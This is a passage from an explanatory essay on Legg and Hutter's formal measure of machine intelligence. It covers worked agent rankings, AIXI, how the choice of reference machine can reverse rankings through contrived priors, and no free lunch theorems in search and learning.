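| Y (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.113 |
| Z (5 bits) | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | | 0.253 | 0.266 |

B leads narrowly. An unweighted average of the three values would put B far ahead, 0.77 to 0.40, but the weights nearly cancel this lead because A's one strength is in the simplest environment. Without Z, A would be slightly ahead. The three weights add up to about 0.41, so all the other environments together could weigh up to 0.59, more than enough to reverse the order again.

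Adding the contributions also assumes that B's gains in Y and Z can make up for its loss in X. This requires success in one environment to be comparable with success in another, which *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies as a substantial assumption. Someone who rejects it has only a partial order, in which A and B cannot be ranked against each other.

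### The agents that Legg and Hutter rank

Legg and Hutter test their definition by checking whether it puts some familiar kinds of agent in a sensible order. From lowest to highest, they are:

| Agent | What it does | Legg and Hutter's reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action by chance | It exploits no regularities, so only agents that try to fail do worse |
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | Plays chess | It is useless outside chess |
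| Simple learner | Records which rewards followed each action after each observation; picks the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise | It exploits basic regularities in almost any environment |
| Learner with memory | Does the same, but takes the last two cycles into account | It can also learn patterns such as alternation |
| Planner | Also adds up the next two rewards it expects | It will give up a small reward now for a bigger one next |
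| AIXI | Does whatever gives the highest expected reward over all environments | It is the best by definition |

The planner has an advantage in an environment modelled on a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two cycles, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

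Only AIXI's place in the ranking follows from a proof. For the other agents, Legg and Hutter write that a result is "immediately clear" or holds "in general". Their examples show that memory helps in one environment and planning in another, but an agent's score is a sum over all environments, so these examples don't establish the ranking.

The gap matters even in their own version of *Switch*, which rewards an action only if it differs from the one before. Suppose the simple learner starts with an estimate of zero for both actions and breaks ties with a coin flip. Its first successful switch makes the new action look better than the old one, so it keeps repeating the new action, which earns no reward. It earns about 36% of the available reward, whereas the random agent earns 50%. A simple learner that always tries an untested action first would do slightly better than the random agent, so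 the comparison depends on details missing from the argument.

Memory can also slow learning. With two buttons and a lamp, the simple learner has to make four estimates and the learner with memory has to make 32. Where only the last observation matters, the simple learner will usually learn faster, and early rewards are often the largest because the total can't exceed 1. The overall order is still plausible. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score, and they don't try to place humans. They suggest that a human brain, which evolved to handle human senses, might not score very well compared with some learning algorithms.

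### AIXI

AIXI is an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, before the intelligence measure existed. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) first combines all the environments into a single mixture, in which each contributes to the probability of the next percept according to its weight. The mixture is like a lottery that secretly picks one environment before the agent starts. The paper then defines AIXI as the policy with the highest value in this mixture.

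A policy's value in the lottery is its average value over every environment the lottery might pick, which is the formula for Υ. So no agent can score higher than AIXI if Υ and AIXI use the same universal prior.

A lottery with only two environments shows how AIXI behaves. *Right*, from the earlier lamp examples, has a weight of 1/4. *Left*, where pressing L lights the lamp instead, has a weight of 1/8. Each cycle's reward again counts half as much as the previous cycle's. The best policy is to start with R. If the lamp lights, the agent keeps pressing R forever. If it stays dark, the agent rules out *Right* and presses L from then on. This policy gets a value of 1 in *Right* and 1/2 in *Left*, so its score is 1/4 + 1/16, or about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for starting with L.

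"Always press L" does better than this agent in *Left*, so the top-ranked agent isn't the best in every environment. Hibbard (2015) writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse than it in another. He adds that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth would certainly do better than AIXI on Earth, and that you wouldn't want AIXI to drive your car.

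The proof that AIXI ranks highest also assumes that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a case where none does. An agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t the first time it presses a button, where t is the number of the cycle, and nothing after that. It can always get slightly more by waiting another cycle, but it gets nothing if it never presses the button. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward doesn't exclude such cases, because the total here never exceeds 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that discounting later rewards guarantees a best policy.

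No computer can run AIXI, because its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Hibbard explains that to find the shortest program for something, we can run all the short programs and see which of them produce it. Suppose a 50-bit program works, but a 40-bit one is still running. It might eventually produce the right output or run forever, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine which. The search therefore gives an upper limit on the complexity but never confirms the exact figure. Even if someone supplied all the weights, AIXI would have to consider every possible future in every environment, so real systems can only approximate it.

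Listing the environments runs into the same problem as listing policies, since no program can pick out exactly the programs that always answer. Wyeth and Hutter therefore include programs that may stop answering, which can be interpreted as the agent dying. In one example, a cautious action pays 1 every time, and a risky one is equally likely to pay 2 or to end everything and pay nothing. If each reward counts for half as much as the one before, and the weights sum to 1, always choosing the cautious action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

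### Simple environments and easy ones

Short programs contribute by far the most to the score, as Legg and Hutter say. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long, perfect chess adds less than 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. The same is true of medicine, engineering and anything else that takes a long program to describe. An agent could excel at everything people care about and still score lower than one that is slightly better at a few games with very short programs.

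Part of the reply is that simple environments can be hard. A short program can make the lamp light only when the agent's press matches the next binary digit of √2, and an agent that only keeps track of recent presses will probably do no better than chance. Legg and Hutter also imagine a complex environment that is easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Favouring short programs is therefore not the same as favouring easy tasks, though many of the shortest programs surely produce easy ones.

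In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) also suggest measuring complexity relative to some background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. An environment's weight then depends on how many more bits a computer with access to Wikipedia needs to produce it. If chess took only 50 more bits, its weight would rise to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is still tiny but about 10²⁸⁶ times its previous weight. This would bring the measure closer to the abilities people value, but it would also give up much of the measure's intended neutrality, because someone has to choose the background knowledge.

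### Agents with other goals

Υ takes rewards as given, so it measures ability only in agents that use their ability to pursue them. A capable agent that doesn't want the rewards gets a low score. Legg and Hutter allow for this when they say that the random agent scores lowest among agents that aren't trying to do badly. An agent that tried to get as little reward as possible across all environments would have the lowest score, although it would need to make the same predictions as AIXI.

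It is also odd that the rewards come from the environment. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) acknowledges that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents. When a person touches something hot, for example, the pain comes from the person. But if agents controlled their own rewards, a perfect agent could give itself the maximum. The paper therefore says the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. For simplicity, it includes this system in the environment.

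Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI pursue any goal that assigns a number to each history, as long as the number doesn't depend on what happens infinitely far in the future. This answers the complaint that AIXI can only pursue rewards, but it doesn't produce a neutral ranking of agents with different goals, because someone still has to choose the goals used to score them.

### Computing time

The score depends only on an agent's policy, so the amount of computation the agent uses doesn't affect it. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to include them, and if they aren't, it would be strange to deny that some vastly more powerful machine was intelligent. They also point out that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Agents that learn from little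 data do score higher on their measure, since slow learners miss rewards.

The rat example is persuasive about the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", but ignoring computation hides much of what a real mind has to do. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment with a short description can take a lot of computation to predict, and that an agent can avoid much of this computation by doing the work once and reusing the result. Reuse makes no difference to AIXI, which has unlimited time.

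### Goertzel's measures

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposes measures that apply to agents with particular surroundings and limited resources. He separates goals from environments and lets the user choose the weights of both. Leaving out a factor for the time that suits each goal, his "pragmatic general intelligence" is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · w(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g), added up over all environments μ and goals g

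Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, w(g, μ) is the weight of a goal in that environment, and V(π, μ, g) is how well the agent can expect to achieve it. Suppose a user expects to be in X eight times out of ten and in Y and Z once each, with one goal in each environment. A now scores 0.75 and B scores 0.58. This score is far more useful than Υ to someone buying a machine, but each choice of weights gives its own ranking.

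A second version divides each result by the computing resources used to achieve it. This is crude because it can rank a weak agent that uses little computing above a far more successful one. An agent that achieves 0.9 with 100 units of computing scores 0.009, while one that achieves 0.1 with a single unit scores 0.1, more than ten times as much. An agent that always presses R would be hard to beat, since it needs almost no computing. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating low computing use and success as separate objectives. That avoids the problem, but it gives only a partial order, as Havel's axes do.

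Goertzel measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's success is spread. With equal weights and costs for X, Y and Z, A has a breadth of about 1.04 bits and B about 1.54, close to the maximum of 1.58. An agent that achieved only 0.01 in each would have the maximum breadth, so breadth doesn't measure ability.

### Is Occam's razor a good reason for the weights?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to define intelligence as performance across many environments but reject the use of Occam's razor. In decision theory, Υ is an ordinary Bayesian calculation that lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and averages the results. Dominitz and Manski say that people understand "simple" in very different ways, and that they know of no serious reason to believe simpler environments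 are more likely to be real. Nature contains both simple things, such as elementary particles, and complex ones, such as galaxies.

Legg and Hutter can answer the first complaint, since Kolmogorov complexity is exactly defined once someone has chosen a reference machine. They have less of an answer to the second. People consider a preference for simplicity rational, and IQ tests reward it, but neither fact shows that the world is probably simple. Dominitz and Manski note that a recent defence of Occam's razor in machine learning treats simplicity as a means to good predictions, without assuming that the truth is simple.

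Two rules, *maximin* and *minimax regret*, don't need probabilities. Maximin judges a choice by its worst result. Minimax regret judges it by the most it could fall short of the best choice for the actual state of the world. Both prefer B to A in the three-environment example, but neither can rank agents over all computable environments. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is zero. Others work like a combination lock, giving a reward of 1 for one particular sequence of opening presses and nothing for any other. For any agent, there is a long enough lock that it will almost certainly fail to open, although an agent with the combination built in would open it at once. Every agent's regret can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1, so all agents tie under this rule too.

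So a ranking over all computable environments needs weights, and if their total is finite, they must eventually become small for complex environments, whether or not the world is simple. This supports a weak form of Legg and Hutter's choice, but not their rule of halving the weight for each additional bit of complexity. Dividing by four instead would give X, Y and Z weights of 1/16, 1/64 and 1/1,024, and A would score 0.059 to B's 0.046.

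## Does the ranking survive a change of reference machine?

Legg and Hutter's weights come from program lengths, and the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Their definition requires a universal reference machine but doesn't specify which one. The same agents can rank in opposite orders under two different universal machines, and nobody has found a neutral way to choose between the machines.

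### Why a constant is enough to reverse a ranking

Suppose U and V are both universal machines. Because U is universal, there is a fixed string, a translator, that makes U run any program for V when we put it in front of that program. If the translator is 200 bits long, nothing needs more than 200 extra bits on U. A second translator sets a similar limit in the other direction. The two complexities of any object x therefore satisfy

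|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c is the length of the longer translator. It depends on the two machines but not on x.

For many purposes, such a constant is harmless. Two hundred bits make little difference to the complexity of a billion-bit string. The constant also does little harm in Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by averaging the predictions of all programs, weighted toward short ones. On any computable sequence, it makes at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity in errors, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of them.

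The ranking is more fragile because complexity is in the exponent of an environment's weight. Adding 200 bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. A change of machine can alter the order because it can make some environments simpler and others more complex. If every environment's complexity changed by the same amount, every score would be multiplied by the same factor and the order would stay the same.

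Very small changes in complexity can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, environments X, Y and Z had complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and agent B beat agent A by 0.266 to 0.253. Suppose that on another machine the complexities are 1, 4 and 5 bits. The weights are now 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32, so A scores 0.450 + 0.013 + 0.003 = 0.466 and B scores 0.250 + 0.056 + 0.028 = 0.334. A is now well ahead, although no complexity changed by more than one bit.

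*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if changing the reference machine changes each environment's complexity by at most c bits, an environment's share of the total weight can change by a factor of up to 4ᶜ. With c = 10, that is about a million. The same limit applies to the ratio of two environments' weights. The example reaches it, since X went from twice the weight of Y to eight times.

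Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme case, using the same trick as the programming language in which half of all texts mean "always press L". Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results. An ordinary universal machine fed random bits has only about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of printing that record. A machine modified to print the record when its input is 0, and to run whatever follows a 1 as an ordinary program, prints it more than half the time. In the same way, a designer could give about half the total weight to a lamp that follows those million tosses.

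### A prior that makes every policy equal

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* works out how such choices affect AIXI and the intelligence measure. Many of Leike and Hutter's proofs use a simple fact about universal priors. If you divide all the weights in a universal prior by 1,000 and give the freed 99.9% to a single computable environment, the result is still a universal prior, because every environment still has some weight.

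Suppose the favoured environment gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent's first press is L, and 0 for ever if it is R. Every policy that starts with L then scores more than 0.999 and every policy that starts with R scores less than 0.001, so the agent's later actions have little effect on its score.

Leike and Hutter's **indifference prior** removes even that difference. It is for an agent whose score counts only its first m rewards. Each program on the new machine starts with m extra bits, one for each cycle, and a 1 swaps the two buttons for that cycle. If m is 2, the environment *Right*, where pressing R lights the lamp, comes in four equally weighted versions, starting with 00, 01, 10 and 11. Whatever the agent presses, one version lights the lamp twice, one lights it only in the first cycle, one only in the second, and one never. The same cancellation happens in every other environment,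 so all policies tie for the highest intelligence.

This machine is plainly contrived. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the agent's later presses matter if it still cares about rewards after cycle m. The next construction has neither weakness.

### The threat of hell

The **dogmatic prior** can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, called the dogma. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent obeys the dogma. After the first disobedient action, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The ordinary mixture gets only ε times as much weight, where ε is a small number chosen in advance.

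With ε = 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 that disobedience leads to hell. Disobeying is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture would give the maximum reward forever. AIXI therefore obeys whenever the expected reward from obeying exceeds 0.01. Below that, it may disobey.

Experience doesn't correct the mistake. While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. The agent can test the threat only by disobeying. A system that only predicts is in a better position, because it sees the next symbol whether or not it predicted correctly.

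The loss of reward can be large. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. If AIXI is choosing among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep it playing a poor one forever, as long as that machine pays something.

### Any computable policy can come close to the top

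AIXI isn't computable, but computable policies can come as close as we like to its score, or to the score of any other policy. The proof uses a lookup table that copies the first k actions of the policy it imitates. After that it can do anything, because discounting makes distant rewards nearly worthless. If each reward counts for half as much as the one before, copying ten cycles is enough to get within 0.001. For the agent with two buttons and a lamp, that takes a table of 1,023 entries. If each reward counts for 95% as much as the one before, the same accuracy takes 135 cycles and about 4 × 10⁴⁰ entries. The proof shows that the right table exists but doesn't give a way to fill it in.

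Together with the dogmatic prior, this result lets a designer put AIXI near the bottom of the ranking. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum on the chosen measure. If the designer gives AIXI a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI will also score close to the minimum, even though it is still the best agent under its own prior.

The trick also works if we keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. We put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent takes AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it takes any other. AIXI then scores almost 0, and any agent that starts differently scores almost 1.

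Finally, for any computable policy, there is a measure on which it scores within ε of the maximum. The designer makes the policy the dogma of the measure's prior. Even AIXI then has to imitate the policy, so the policy scores almost as well as AIXI. Leike and Hutter point out that even a policy of doing nothing can be within ε of maximum intelligence.

This complicates the continuum of intelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe, because each universal prior puts its own AIXI at the far end.

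### Without weights, no policy ranks above another

The cautious rule from the first lamp example uses no weights, so perhaps it could give a ranking that doesn't depend on the machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seems like an achievement that doesn't depend on particular weights.

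Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal once all computable environments count. "Always press L" came below three other policies when the only environments were *Right* and *Switch*, but in an environment where L lights the lamp, nothing does better. The proof builds such a "buddy environment" for any policy:

1. Suppose someone says that policy Q beats policy P. The two must act differently somewhere, so find the first history where they do.
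2. Build an environment that produces the percepts in that history.
3. At the point where P and Q differ, the environment pays 1 for ever if the agent acts as P does, and 0 for ever if it doesn't.
4. P does better than Q in this environment, so Q doesn't beat P.

The buddy environment is computable even if P isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. So the cautious rule ranks no policy above any other, and the order in Legg and Hutter's ranking comes entirely from the weights.

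If we give P's buddy environment nearly all the weight, P scores higher than Q. If we give that weight to Q's buddy instead, Q scores higher. So for any two deterministic policies that act differently after some history both could reach, some universal prior ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher, provided that every reward has some weight in the total.

### Looking for a natural machine

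An obvious response is that these machines are freaks, and that we should use a natural one. One possible test of naturalness is that the machine and some ordinary machine U can translate each other's programs cheaply. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits for the translators, leaving out small constants:

| Machine | Bits to run it on U | Bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior with lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) | m |
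| Dogmatic prior with policy π and margin ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U simulates itself. An upper limit on translator length would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a lifetime of 1,000 cycles adds about 1,000 bits to the translator. The limit is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.001, running U on the dogmatic machine takes only 10 extra bits, and running the dogmatic machine on U also takes a short program if the dogma is as simple as "do nothing". As Leike and Hutter say, the test only moves the choice to U, the machine from which we measure the translations.

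Müller tried to avoid choosing any starting machine. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard for others to imitate. The machine that favours one record of a million coin tosses can imitate an ordinary machine using one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs the whole record to imitate it. He therefore considered feeding random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine processes the rest of its input as some other machine would, so we can think of it as having turned into that machine. Müller considered only the steps that lead to universal machines. If, in the long run, this random walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural the machines are.

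He proved that no such shares exist. There is an endless series of universal machines in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. Each turns into an ordinary machine if all the bits it reads are 0, and into the next machine in the series otherwise. The chance of staying in the series forever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29, so the walk may never return to where it started.

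The walk settles on some smaller sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. If one set works, so does the set we get by renaming all the outputs according to a computable rule. Müller gives the example of describing the particles in a box of gas, where we can list the positions first or the velocities first. He argues that because we can always rename things this way, any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. This is a persuasive argument against a purely mathematical solution. People can still agree on a machine for practical reasons, as they agree on units of length, but changing the machine can reverse the order of two items in the ranking, while changing units never reverses the order of two lengths.

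Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the need for a choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies priors for predicting sequences and proves that any weighted average of the priors from all universal machines is also the prior of a single universal machine, and vice versa. Averaging therefore gives exactly the same range of priors as choosing one machine.

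### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Even if no single reference machine is natural, we can reject machines with obvious biases. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose a condition that rules out one such bias. They allow rewards from −1 to 1, where a negative reward is a punishment. Every environment then has a mirror image that gives the same observations but reverses the sign of every reward. An environment and its mirror image must be equally complex when measured on that machine.

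Any universal machine can be modified to meet this condition. Each program on the modified machine starts with the keyword POS or NEG. POS runs the rest of the program normally, and NEG runs it with the rewards reversed, so every program for an environment has a counterpart of the same length for the environment's mirror image.

An agent also has a mirror image, which acts as the agent would if rewards and punishments were swapped. On a symmetric machine, the two have opposite scores, such as 0.2 and −0.2. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score must be 0. For example, "Always press R" may do well in *Right*, but it does equally badly in the mirror image of *Right*, and the two results cancel.

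This also excludes machines on which every agent gets a positive score because one very short program rewards them all. But symmetry doesn't determine the order of agents that respond to rewards. One such agent follows a policy that starts with L, repeats its press after a reward and changes it after a punishment. In this example, a lit lamp gives a reward of 1/2 and a dark one gives −1/2, for two cycles only.

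- In one environment, the first press always lights the lamp, and the second lights it only if it repeats the first. The policy gets 1 here. In the mirror image, it gets −1/2 and then 1/2, so its total is 0.
- In another environment, the first press always lights the lamp, but the second lights it only if it differs from the first. The policy gets 0 here and −1 in the mirror image.

The policy's score is positive on a symmetric machine that gives nearly all the weight to the first pair of environments, and negative on one that gives more weight to the second pair. "Always press L" scores 0 on both machines, so it ranks below the policy on the first and above it on the second.

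A negative score also may not mean low intelligence. A student who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know as much as one who gets them all right. Alexander and Hutter therefore suggest ignoring the minus sign if we want to measure how consistently an agent can push rewards to either extreme. By that measure, an agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as AIXI seeks reward is as intelligent as AIXI.

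Researchers have used symmetry to remove other biases. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) builds a prior by running every valid program of up to 13 instructions on a tiny machine. The machine's tape starts out full of zeros, so zeros are easier to produce, and the first bit of output was a 1 with probability only 0.278. Ozelim and Zenil corrected this by treating each output and its opposite (with every 0 and 1 swapped) alike. They then measured how far language models' predictions were from those of the corrected prior, and they describe these distances as relative to it. A model that is far from this prior might be closer to another machine's.

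### What doesn't depend on the machine

*Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a prediction as part of a theory based on universal machines only if it holds for every choice of machine. Under this rule, no ranking of two policies that act differently would count as a result of Legg and Hutter's measure.

At least two theorems about agents hold for any reference machine, though neither ranks agents. AIXI's forecasts of the rewards from its own policy eventually become accurate in any computable environment, whatever prior AIXI uses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, for an agent that models itself as part of the world, a prior favouring short programs always makes the agent's policy informative about its surroundings.

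Asymptotic optimality comes closer to a ranking. It requires that in every environment of some class, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best it could expect from its current position shrinks toward zero over time. There are no weights to choose, because the agent has to succeed in all the environments. AIXI doesn't meet this requirement because it explores too little. BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration, meets a weaker version in which only the gap's average over time has to shrink toward zero.

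*A Model-Free Universal AI* presents AIQI, an agent that predicts the rewards from each action without modelling the environment, and sometimes acts at random. With suitable settings, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable eventually stays below any chosen ε, provided that its hypotheses include the correct one about its own future rewards. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this in all computable environments if ε is less than 1/4.

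But asymptotic optimality is a strange test of intelligence, and it only sorts agents into those that pass and those that fail. It compares an agent's performance with the best the agent could do from its current situation, so an agent that jumps into an inescapable pit on the first day passes if no action in the pit earns any reward. The test also has no deadline, so an agent can waste a million years and still pass. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are very likely to lead to extreme losses or danger.

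The alternative is to accept that the ranking is relative and choose the machine for a purpose. Alexander and Hutter suggest this could be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, for example, we could use a machine on which chess environments have very short programs. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but like Goertzel's user-chosen weights, it gives up the aim of a single universal ranking.

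Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, also give up on absolute simplicity. They note that any probability distribution can be described as a preference for simplicity if we design a language that gives likely things short descriptions. They replace simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning everything a predictor already has access to. Specifying *Hamlet* may take the whole text from one vantage point and only the title from another. They give the universal machine this background information as a second input, and suggest that people could agree on the basic machine while each keeping their own background information.

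They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only if its program contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. This is a good reason to worry less about the choice of machine when the task is prediction. It doesn't show that the ranking of agents survives a change of machine, because good predictions don't guarantee good actions. For example, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can predict the results of its own policy very well and still never try a better one.

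## Do no free lunch theorems rule out general intelligence?

Legg and Hutter's ranking gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. If every possible problem had the same weight, every method would do equally well on average, so none would rank above another. Researchers call results of this kind no free lunch theorems, and several writers have used them to argue that general intelligence is impossible or that the term has no clear meaning. The theorems don't show that general intelligence is impossible, and they only partly support the claim that the term is unclear. A related result shows, without averaging over problems, that no computer program is the best learner.

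### Three points and eight functions

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known no free lunch theorem, which is about search, in 1997. A search method looks at points one at a time, never repeats a point, and learns a point's value only by looking at it. It can use the values it has found to decide where to look next. A function assigns a value to every point, and there are finitely many points and possible values. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that, for any number of looks and any way of scoring the values found, all search methods achieve a given score on the same number of functions. Averaged evenly over all functions, then, no method does better than any other, including looking at random.

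Suppose there are three points, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1 by checking as few points as possible. Each way of assigning values to the points is a function, so there are 2³ = 8 functions. In the table, 100 is the function with a 1 at the first point and 0 at the other two.

| Function | Looks needed in the order 1, 2, 3 | In the order 3, 2, 1 | In the order 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
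| 000 | Never finds a 1 | Never | Never |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 001 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every search order succeeds on the first look for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one. A method that chooses where to look next based on what it has found gets the same results. Whichever point it checks first, four of the eight functions have a 0 there and four have a 1. Each group of four splits evenly again at the next point it checks, so the method can't use the values it has seen to predict the rest.

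The same counting applies to the agent with two buttons and a lamp. Over two cycles, the lamp can be lit or dark after each of six sequences of presses (L, R, LL, LR, RL and RR), so there are 2⁶ = 64 deterministic environments. Any deterministic policy produces each of the four possible lamp sequences in exactly 16 of them. If the environments are weighted equally, every policy, including "always press L", therefore lights the lamp half the time on average.

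### Smaller sets of problems

The tie disappears if we drop some of the functions. Suppose the only possible functions are 100 and 010. The order 1, 2, 3 needs 1.5 looks on average, and the order 3, 2, 1 needs 2.5. If we add 001, both orders need two looks on average.

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that all methods tie on a set of equally likely functions, whatever the scoring rule, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function in the set. The set {100, 010} isn't closed, because shuffling 100 can give 001.

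For three points, the functions fall into four groups by how many 1s they have. A closed set contains either all or none of each group, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets. There are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets, so about 6% are closed. This share shrinks fast as the number of points grows. With ten points, 2,047 of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ non-empty sets are closed.

Igel and Toussaint argue that the small share of sets that are closed aren't the ones that matter in practice, because real problems usually have some notion of neighbouring points. Suppose three points are in a row, their values can be 0, 1 or 2, and neighbouring values never differ by more than 1. The function 012 is allowed, but swapping its last two values gives 021, whose first two values differ by 2, so the set isn't closed. Any such limit on steepness prevents a set from being closed, and so does ruling out functions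 with the maximum number of dips. A temperature map, for example, stops being plausible if someone shuffles its values among the towns.

Igel and Toussaint also extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All methods then perform equally well on average under every scoring rule if and only if functions that are shuffled versions of each other are equally likely. Randomly chosen probabilities have zero chance of meeting this condition.

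### What Wolpert thinks the theorems still show

It is tempting to conclude that the theorems don't matter, since their condition almost never holds. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never recommended treating all functions as equally likely. He uses the even average as a tool for comparing methods. The expected score of a method is

Σ P(f) · (the method's score on f), added up over all functions f

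where P(f) is the probability of meeting the function f. The probabilities describe the world and the scores describe the method. A method does well if its high scores coincide with the likely functions, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with the problems.

Knowing that the probabilities are unequal doesn't tell us which method to use. If the possible functions are 010 and 001 instead of 100 and 010, the order 1, 2, 3 needs 2.5 looks on average and the order 3, 2, 1 needs 1.5, which reverses the earlier result. Wolpert proves more generally that if we average evenly over all possible probability distributions, every search method again does equally well. So a searcher needs a reason to expect one uneven distribution rather than another.

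His most striking example comes from machine learning. Scientists usually choose between learning methods by cross-validation: they hold back some of the data, train each method on the rest, and pick the one that best predicts the held-back data. Now suppose a second scientist uses "anti-cross-validation" and picks the method that predicts worst. Both scientists do equally well on unseen cases when results are averaged evenly over all functions. Nobody would choose methods the second way, but according to Wolpert, the assumption about the world that justifies preferring cross-validation has never been formally stated.

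This is a version of David Hume's problem of justifying inferences from the past to the future, as Wolpert acknowledges. It affects people as much as machines, so it can't show that machines in particular lack general intelligence. It does show that anyone who calls a method good in general is assuming something about which problems are likely, even if only that the future will resemble the past.

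The theorem also allows one method to beat another more often than it loses. In the table, the order 1, 2, 3 finds a 1 sooner than the order 3, 1, 2 on three functions, each time by one look. The order 3, 1, 2 is quicker on two functions, by one look on one and two looks on the other, so the averages are equal. Wolpert speculates that differences like this might eventually justify cross-validation.

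### A free lunch under the universal distribution

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replace the even average with the universal distribution, which gives more weight to functions with shorter programs, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. A function's program can use the list of points and the list of possible values. They prove that some search methods do better than others under this distribution if there are enough points.

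The proof uses functions with a single 1, called needle-in-a-haystack functions. A program that puts the 1 at the first of a million points is short, and it stays the same length with a billion points. But there aren't enough short programs to cover all million positions, so at least one position needs a program of about 19 bits or more, and this minimum rises as points are added. With enough points, the function for that position and the function for the first point must have different weights. Each is a shuffled version of the other, so the condition for a tie fails. A second theorem shows there is also a free lunch when the score is the number of looks needed to find the highest value.

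How many points are enough depends on the reference machine, and its designer can make this number as large as they like. The designer could require every program for a function on up to a million points to start with a fixed-length code that specifies how to shuffle the function's values. All shuffled versions of a function would then be equally complex, and all methods would tie on problems of that size. The indifference prior uses a similar trick.

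The free lunch may also be small, for two reasons:

- For any computable search method, a short program can find the function on which it does worst. The program simulates the method on every function and picks one where the highest value is at the last point the method looks at. This program is only a little longer than the method's own program, however many points there are. The worst function therefore always keeps some minimum weight, and the average number of looks has to grow in proportion to the number of points.
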